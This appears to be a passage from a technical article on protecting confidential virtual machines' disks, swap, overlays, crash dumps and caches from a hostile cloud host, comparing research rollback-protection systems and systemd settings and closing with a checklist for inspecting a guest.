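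Varmail calls fsync every four operations, and each call waits for a reply from the backup. In the HDFS test, Rollbaccine was also 208 times as fast as Nimble, an earlier system that protects against rollback, when Nimble recorded every write separately. Nimble's developers normally group 100 writes, which is faster but lets the host undo writes that the program treats as permanent.

In one recovery test, the restart took almost 11 minutes. The primary then needed 11 seconds to fetch 2.4 GB of hashes and about 395 seconds to check its 600 GB disk. To save memory, an owner can arrange the hashes in a tree and keep the lower levels on disk. This reduced the memory needed to 0.15 GB or even 9.6 MB, with only a modest slowdown.

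The main weakness is that a cloud provider can shut down all the machines at once, which erases the hashes from every machine's memory. Rollbaccine still won't accept old data, but it can't recover the current data. Chu and colleagues consider this acceptable, since a provider can always deny service and the customer would notice. But the owner can't switch off the whole group overnight to save money, and has to pay for at least one extra VM with its own disk. Placing the backup with a different provider would make a simultaneous shutdown less likely, but every fsync would take longer.

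### Registering the state with an outside service

Red Hat wrote in May 2026 that Linux didn't seem to have a good strategy or suitable mechanisms against replay. Two research systems have appeared since then, and both use an outside service to store a small record of the disk's state instead of a second copy of the disk.

In August 2026, Giantsidi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, presented ShieldZFS, a modified version of the ZFS filesystem. ZFS stores a checksum of each block in the block that points to it, forming a tree, but a host can recompute the checksums after changing the data. ShieldZFS replaces them with SHA-256 hashes and registers the top of the tree with a service called CoRE, which runs on several confidential VMs.

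Updating the whole tree at every fsync would be slow, so ZFS first writes recent changes to a log. ShieldZFS chains the log's blocks together:

hₖ = SHA-256(hₖ₋₁ ‖ log block k)

The latest hash covers all earlier blocks and their order. At each fsync, ShieldZFS writes the new log block, registers its hash with CoRE and waits for confirmation. When a guest mounts the disk again, it first proves its identity to CoRE through attestation, then gets the registered hashes. If the disk or the log doesn't match them, the mount fails. CoRE accepts only one active guest per filesystem, so the host can't run two copies that each treat their own state as current.

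CoRE stores 216 bytes for each filesystem, and one registration takes about 0.7 milliseconds on ordinary VMs. ShieldZFS was less than 10% slower than ZFS in most of the application tests, but 1.7 times slower in Varmail. In confidential VMs, network connections were slower, and Varmail took up to twice as long again. Switching from ext4 to ZFS, even without ShieldZFS, made the PostgreSQL test 1.2 to 2 times slower.

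Giantsidi and colleagues also attacked the log in 63 ways, for example by removing blocks or changing their order. ShieldZFS detected all the attacks, while plain ZFS missed those in which the attacker also corrected the checksums. The tests had earlier exposed a prototype's failure to properly check the first block of the log.

CVM-Store, which Sommer and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published in October 2026, uses an outside counter service instead. CVM-Store groups writes into epochs and asks the service to advance the counter at the end of each one. After a crash, the host can roll the guest back only to the last confirmed epoch. The program loses at most one epoch of writes if it waits for each confirmation, and up to two if it doesn't.

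With large files, CVM-Store read at up to 13.3 GiB/s and wrote at 6.6 GiB/s on a single processor core, close to the limits of the drive. In those tests, it contacted the counter service only at shutdown. When it waited for confirmation at every fsync, it still matched ext4 in saving a 105 GB model checkpoint, at about 6.5 GB/s. In a simulated mail server with many small files, it reached only 29% of ext4's speed.

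It also can't serve as a root filesystem, because programs have to use its own interface instead of the usual Linux file operations and can't modify a file after writing it. It is better suited to checkpoints, logs and model weights. Like the other systems, it doesn't hide which parts of the disk the guest uses.

Red Hat's statement still describes what an owner can get from a standard Linux distribution. Rollbaccine, PAC, ShieldZFS and CVM-Store are research software that owners would have to install and maintain themselves, and CVM-Store also needs a modified kernel. But Esposito and Kuznetsov made a stronger claim in their talk, that a full rollback "always remains possible". That is true if all the evidence of the current state is on the disk. Rollbaccine and ShieldZFS show that a guest can reject an old copy of the disk if another trusted machine keeps a record of the current state,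 and that the overhead is moderate for programs that don't call fsync constantly.

An owner who depends on such a service has to keep it running. While CoRE is unavailable, a guest can't mount a ShieldZFS disk or complete an fsync. The owner also has to decide which guests may register a new state, because a vulnerable old version of the guest software could register harmful changes as genuine.

Rollback protection also interferes with restoring ordinary backups. If an update damages a database, the owner may want to restore yesterday's copy, but the guest can't distinguish this from an attack. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2025) proposes Rebound, a system that allows a rollback if a policy authorizes it and records each one in a tamper-evident log.

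## Where writes go: overlays, persistent volumes and swap

A dm-verity disk is read-only, but a running Linux system constantly writes logs, temporary files and downloads. When memory runs short, it may also write parts of its memory to disk. The root hash covers none of these writes. Whether they stay secret, unaltered and current, and whether an outside verifier can tell what they contain, depends on where they go:

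| Destination | Secret from the host | Unaltered | Current | What a verifier can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest memory | Yes | Yes | Until the next restart | The starting content |
| Encrypted overlay on a dm-verity disk | Yes | Base yes, changes only with integrity tags | Base yes, changes no | The base |
| Encrypted copy of a dm-verity disk | Yes | Only with integrity tags | No | The original image |
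| Unencrypted swap | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Swap encrypted with a throwaway key | Yes | Only with integrity tags | No | Nothing |
| EFI boot partition | No | Only signed or measured files | Only if the verifier rejects old versions | The measured boot files |

### Writes that stay in memory

Wilke and Scopelliti's tool keeps `/home`, `/tmp` and `/var` in memory, each in its own tmpfs, and copies the existing files there at boot. An overlay avoids most of this copying. It presents a read-only lower directory and a writable upper one as a single directory. The first time a program writes to a file, Linux copies the whole file to the upper directory and changes the copy.

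The kernel parameter `systemd.volatile=overlay` mounts such an overlay on the entire root filesystem and keeps the upper directory in a tmpfs. If the root hash covers only `/usr`, `systemd.volatile=yes` starts the guest with an otherwise empty root in memory, so the host can't supply an `/etc`.

AWS's attestable images also keep their writes in memory. The documentation attributes this to the erofs filesystem, but erofs only provides the read-only base, so a tmpfs or an overlay has to receive the writes.

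The processor protects data in a tmpfs like the rest of the guest's memory. However, the host can restart the guest at any time, which resets a count of wrong passwords stored there, just as restoring an old disk would. Data like this count still needs a record outside the guest.

Memory use is the other drawback. Suppose an inference server comes as a container image of 8 GB, which unpacks to 20 GB, and the guest has 64 GB of RAM:

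- While unpacking, the container engine may hold both versions, or 28 GB.
- A tmpfs can by default grow to half the RAM, here 32 GB, which leaves 4 GB for all other writes to it.
- An update that unpacks the new version before deleting the old one needs up to 56 GB and fails.
- In a guest with 32 GB of RAM, the limit is 16 GB, and even the first version doesn't fit.

Linux can't discard files in a tmpfs to free memory, because no other copy exists. A large container image is therefore better stored on its own dm-verity disk, so that only the parts in use take up memory. According to systemd's *CHANGES WITH 260* (2026), systemd can now use an additional TPM register to record each dm-verity image it opens.

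### A writable layer that survives restarts

The upper directory can instead sit on an encrypted volume. The initramfs opens the base with dm-verity, unlocks the encrypted volume and joins the two in an overlay. Changes then survive a restart, and unchanged files still come from the verified base.

When Esposito and Kuznetsov spoke at FOSDEM in early 2026, systemd's standard tools couldn't combine `roothash=` with a persistent overlay. They described an unfinished design for `usrhash=` in which systemd-repart creates an empty, encrypted root filesystem on first boot. The guest then mounts the verified `/usr` inside it and adds an overlay that stores any changes on the encrypted disk.

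By June, systemd supported encrypted overlays through its system and configuration extensions, Sinha (2026) reports in *Full disk encryption for confidential computing guests in the cloud*. These extensions already used overlays to add files to `/usr` and `/etc`, and they have a mode that makes the merged directories writable. systemd's *NEWS* (2026) lists new services in version 261 that merge extensions for the main system while the initramfs is still running, so extensions can affect early boot as well. An owner who doesn't want any extensions can turn off merging on the kernel command line.

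With a persistent overlay, a matching root hash no longer shows that the guest is using the verified files. Linux looks in the upper directory first, so a changed file there hides the verified file of the same name. If an intruder replaces `/usr/bin/sshd`, the replacement runs again after every restart, while the launch measurement and the root hash stay the same. The original program is still on the dm-verity disk and would pass every check, but the guest never reads it. An intruder can also delete a file, such as a list of revoked certificates, and the upper directory then stores a marker that hides the original.

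Changes to the measured boot files alter an instance's measurement after a restart, but changes in an overlay on a separate disk do not. AWS's documentation says more broadly that persistent software changes alter the measurement.

An overlay can also leave a guest running outdated software without any attack. Suppose an administrator installs a patched library, which goes into the upper directory, and a year later the owner releases a new base image with a newer version. The guest keeps using the year-old library because the overlay hides the new one. The measurement still matches the latest release, so the verifier can't tell that a vulnerable library is in use. Owners should therefore empty the overlay's program directories whenever they change the base image.

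systemd 261 added a partial defense called `RestrictFileSystemAccess=`, which only lets programs run from a signed dm-verity filesystem. At first it blocked every program in an overlay. According to systemd's notes for version 262, it now allows a program whose data comes from the verified base and blocks one from the writable upper directory. This requires Linux 7.2 or later. The setting restricts programs, but a changed configuration file can still make a genuine program do something harmful, and a genuine interpreter may still read a changed script as data.

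A simpler design avoids overlays on program directories. Edgeless Systems' Constellation keeps data that must survive a restart on a separate state disk with authenticated encryption, although that disk also holds the Kubernetes programs that Constellation downloads. If a guest stores only data on its writable disk, it can mount the disk with the `noexec`, `nosuid` and `nodev` options. These stop Linux from directly running programs on the disk, granting extra privileges through its files or treating its files as devices.

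### Copying the verified disk with dm-clone

Overlays become awkward if a system has several volumes, since each volume needs its own overlay. Esposito and Kuznetsov suggest dm-clone for such cases. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, dm-clone makes a one-to-one copy of a read-only device on a writable one. The guest can use the cloned device while the copying continues in the background.

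systemd's *clonetab(5)* explains the configuration. Each line of `/etc/clonetab` names the new device, a source, a destination and a small metadata device, which records which regions dm-clone has already copied. Regions are 4 KB by default. In a confidential VM, the source would be a dm-verity device and the destination an encrypted one:

1. A read of a region that dm-clone hasn't copied yet goes to the source, where dm-verity checks it.
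2. A write goes to the destination. If it changes only part of an uncopied region, dm-clone copies the region first.
3. In the background, dm-clone copies the remaining regions and marks each one in the metadata.
4. After the last region, all reads come from the encrypted disk, and the owner can remove the verified original to save space.

At the end of this process, dm-verity no longer protects anything. An overlay keeps unchanged program files under dm-verity permanently, but dm-clone moves them to the encrypted disk, where ordinary AES-XTS won't detect tampering. The destination therefore needs authenticated encryption, which an image policy (a rule about which partitions systemd may use) can require with the value `encryptedwithintegrity`.

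The metadata device also needs protection, though the manual's examples use plain disks for all three devices. If the guest has changed the image's default password, the host can restart the guest and edit the metadata to mark the region with the password file as uncopied. The guest then reads the original file from the source, dm-verity accepts it because it is part of the image, and the default password works again. Encryption with integrity tags prevents such an edit, but the host could still restore an old copy of the metadata.

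Support for dm-clone is very new. Esposito and Kuznetsov reported none in the standard tools at the start of 2026, and in June Sinha still listed it as upcoming. OpenNET's Russian release report, *Выпуск системного менеджера systemd 262* (2026), confirms that version 262 includes it. *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* (Whittaker, 2026) dates the final release to 22 September and says that Debian's development branch accepted it the same day, while packages were ready for Fedora 45. Owners on stable distributions will probably have to wait or set up dm-clone by hand.

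### Swap

Linux can discard a cached file page and read it again later, but a program's working data has no file behind it. If the system has swap space, Linux can write this data there and load it back when the program needs it.

Swapping to an unencrypted disk undoes a confidential VM's memory encryption for the pages swapped out. The guest's kernel reads each page from protected memory, copies it into a buffer shared with the host, and writes it to the host's virtual disk. The host can then read the page, which may contain a user's prompt, a password or a web server's private key. Files in a tmpfs can go to swap too, unless the guest mounts it with the `noswap` option that recent kernels offer.

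Swap doesn't need to survive a restart, so the guest can encrypt it with a random key that exists only in its memory. A line in `/etc/crypttab`, systemd's list of encrypted disks, sets this up:

`swap /dev/vda5 /dev/urandom swap,cipher=aes-xts-plain64,size=512`

The guest generates a new key at every boot and uses dm-crypt without a LUKS header, so the host has no header to edit. After a shutdown, nobody can decrypt the data left on the disk or any copies the host made earlier.

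The key stays the same until shutdown, however, and AES-XTS doesn't detect changes. The host can exploit this while the guest runs:

1. Linux writes a page from the login service to a certain place in the swap space. The host copies the ciphertext.
2. The login service loads its page back. Linux later uses the same place for a page from the web server.
3. The host restores the old ciphertext. When the web server needs its page, Linux decrypts the login service's data without an error and gives it to the web server.

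If the host scrambles a swapped-out page or replaces it with an older copy, the web server might crash or send a visitor someone else's session token. The processor would raise a fault if the host did this to a page in the guest's memory, but it doesn't check pages that come back from swap. Integrity tags would detect a scrambled page but not an older copy.

In principle, swap is easier to protect from replay than a persistent disk. The guest could keep a 32-byte hash of each swapped page in memory and wouldn't have to save the hashes at shutdown. For 16 GiB of swap, the hashes would take up 128 MiB. Standard Linux swap doesn't check pages this way.

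The safest options for swap avoid the disk. Without swap, Linux frees memory by discarding cached files, which it must later reload through dm-verity, and kills a process if that isn't enough. zram instead compresses idle pages and keeps them in memory. If 6 GB of idle data compresses to a third of its size, zram frees 4 GB. The compressed data has the same protection as other guest memory, but compressing and decompressing it takes some processor time. zram saves little memory if the data is already compressed or encrypted. Running without swap is simplest for an inference server with predictable memory needs, while zram suits a guest that runs many mostly idle programs.

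zram can write pages that are idle or don't compress well to an optional backing device, which a confidential VM should leave unset. zswap, a compressed cache in front of ordinary swap, also moves pages to disk by default when it fills up. systemd 261 added `DefaultMemoryZSwapWriteback=`, which sets the system-wide default for whether services' pages may be moved from zswap to disk. Turning this setting off doesn't help if zswap is off, because pages then go straight to the swap disk. Hibernation also writes the guest's memory to disk, so the owner should disable it with the `nohibernate` kernel parameter.

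### Partitions added by the host

A guest whose image contains no swap partition may still end up using one, because systemd has a generator that finds partitions by their type and activates them without any configuration. According to the systemd manual, the generator is on by default. It uses every swap partition on the root filesystem's disk and does not require them to be encrypted.

dm-verity protects the blocks inside a partition, not the partition table that lists the disk's partitions. The host can therefore stop the guest, enlarge its disk, add an unencrypted swap partition and start it again. The boot files and the root hash don't change, so the attestation report looks normal. Once memory runs short, the guest writes its pages to the new partition. The host can hasten this by giving the guest less memory.

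Naming the root disk on the command line doesn't prevent this, because systemd looks for the other partitions even if it didn't find the root partition automatically. An in-memory overlay doesn't prevent it either, since systemd can follow a link from the overlay to the real disk underneath.

Data partitions are subject to more conditions. systemd mounts the first partition of the matching type at `/home`, `/srv` or `/var/tmp`, but only if the directory is empty and the image's own mount list, `/etc/fstab`, doesn't mention it. If a web server publishes files from `/srv` and the image leaves that directory empty, the host can supply the website. For `/var`, the partition's identifier must also match this value:

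identifier = first 128 bits of HMAC-SHA256(machine ID, partition type)

This keeps one installation from mounting another's data by accident. It stops a host only if the machine ID is secret from the host, and if a public image has a fixed ID, anyone with the image can read it. Red Hat's *confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) warns against using the ID as proof of identity, because an attacker can set the same ID on another system.

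The owner can restrict the discovery on the measured command line:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `systemd.gpt_auto=0` | Turns automatic discovery off |
| `systemd.swap=0` | Turns off automatic swap activation |
| `systemd.image_policy=` with `swap=absent` | Allows no swap partition on the disk |
| `systemd.image_policy=` with `swap=unused+absent` | Ignores any swap partition |
| `systemd.image_policy=` with `swap=encrypted` | Requires an encrypted swap partition |

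A policy doesn't have to list every partition type, because systemd normally ignores those it leaves out. An example in the systemd manual requires a dm-verity `/usr`, an encrypted root and encrypted swap, and ignores everything else. But requiring encryption isn't enough against a hostile host, which may have encrypted the partition with a key it knows. A guest that needs no automatic mounts should use `systemd.gpt_auto=0` and list its disks in a measured file.

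If that file identifies an unprotected disk by its label, the host can still substitute another disk with the same label. The image may also create swap on purpose. According to the systemd manual, an owner can ship a small image without swap or data partitions and have systemd-repart add them at first boot. Owners who start from someone else's image should check its `repart.d` directories for definitions of these partitions.

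### Crash dumps, logs and caches

A crash dump is a copy of memory saved for debugging. systemd's coredump service normally saves a crashed program's memory under `/var/lib/systemd/coredump`. When the kernel crashes, the kdump service can start a second kernel and save the whole guest's memory. If a dump goes to an unencrypted disk, the host can read it.

The host can also cause the crash by corrupting one block if the guest uses dm-verity's `panic_on_corruption` option, which is usually the right choice for a guest with secrets. If kdump then writes to an unencrypted disk, the host can get a copy of the guest's memory on demand. A production guest should run without kdump and set `Storage=none` for the coredump service, or send dumps only to storage that the host can't read. When it panics, Linux may also save the last kernel messages in the firmware's settings, which the host may store.

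Logs can reveal users' data in normal operation, for example if an inference server records each prompt. systemd's log service keeps its logs in memory with `Storage=volatile`. The owner can forward them over an encrypted connection to keep them longer. Anything the guest prints to a virtual serial console bypasses the disk and goes directly to the host.

Model download tools usually store files in a cache in the user's home directory. If that directory is in memory, a large model fills it. If it is on an unprotected disk, the host can read the weights and alter them after the tool has checked them. Inference software may also cache GPU code compiled on an earlier run. If the host can change that cache, it can change the code that the server loads at the next start, even though the container image and the weights still match their hashes.

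While a language model answers a request, it keeps intermediate results for every token (a piece of text, often part of a word) in a key-value cache. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer, each storing a key and a value of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache for a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 GB, so some operators move older parts of it to disk. These parts contain information about the users' text, and the host could replay them like swapped memory. Encrypting them with a throwaway key keeps them secret. To prevent replay, the server would have to keep a hash of each part in protected memory, or avoid the disk and recompute what doesn't fit in memory.

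Persistent container volumes come from outside the guest image, and their protection depends on the software that mounts them. According to Corgea, Contrast had no integrity protection for its volumes until version 1.13.0. Earlier versions were also vulnerable to the crafted LUKS2 headers described above, so their users couldn't rely on secrecy either. Kubernetes also offers temporary `emptyDir` volumes, which are normally on the node's disk but are kept in a tmpfs if their medium is set to `Memory`.

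### The EFI boot partition

A guest that boots from its own disk has an EFI system partition, from which the firmware loads the boot loader or UKI. This happens before Linux is running, so neither dm-verity nor dm-crypt can protect the partition. Esposito and Kuznetsov rely on Secure Boot and measured boot instead. These protect particular files, such as UKIs and signed extensions, but not the partition as a whole. The host can read everything on the partition, delete files or restore an older signed UKI.

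The guest should therefore store no secrets on this partition and should trust a file there only if it is signed or the guest's boot software has measured it. For example, systemd 261's optional software TPM keeps its encrypted state there, so the host can replace it with an older copy.

By default, systemd mounts the EFI partition at `/boot` or `/efi` when a program accesses that directory. The kernel then parses a filesystem that the host can modify, which exposes it to the kind of bug Brauner warned about. `systemd.gpt_auto=0` turns off this automatic mount too, and the owner can then mount the partition only for updates. With measured direct boot, QEMU supplies the boot files, so the guest doesn't need an EFI partition.

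### Inspecting a running guest

The following checks show whether a guest uses its disks as planned. They are meant to catch the owner's mistakes, not attacks, because an attacker who controls the guest could fake the output. If the production image doesn't allow logins, the owner can run the checks from a test service in an otherwise identical image.

1. `cat /proc/cmdline` shows the kernel parameters. The expected root hash should be there, along with the settings that restrict partition discovery.
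2. `lsblk -f` lists every block device, its filesystem and where it is mounted. Any mounted partition without a protective layer needs an explanation, and so does any disk that the owner didn't attach.
3. `dmsetup table` shows the protective layers. A `verity` line should contain the expected root hash and neither `ignore_corruption` nor `check_at_most_once`. A `crypt` line should name a real cipher rather than `cipher_null`, and mention `integrity` if the volume should have tags. For a `clone` line, all three underlying devices need checking.
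4. `findmnt` shows the mount options. Data volumes should have `noexec`, `nosuid` and `nodev`. For an overlay, `upperdir` shows where the changes go, and listing the files there reveals what hides the verified base.
5. `swapon --show` should print nothing or list only a zram device. For zram, `/sys/block/zram0/backing_dev` should contain `none`.
6. `cat /proc/sys/kernel/core_pattern` shows where programs' crash dumps go. `cat /sys/kernel/kexec_crash_loaded` should print 0, which means that no second kernel is waiting to save the guest's memory.
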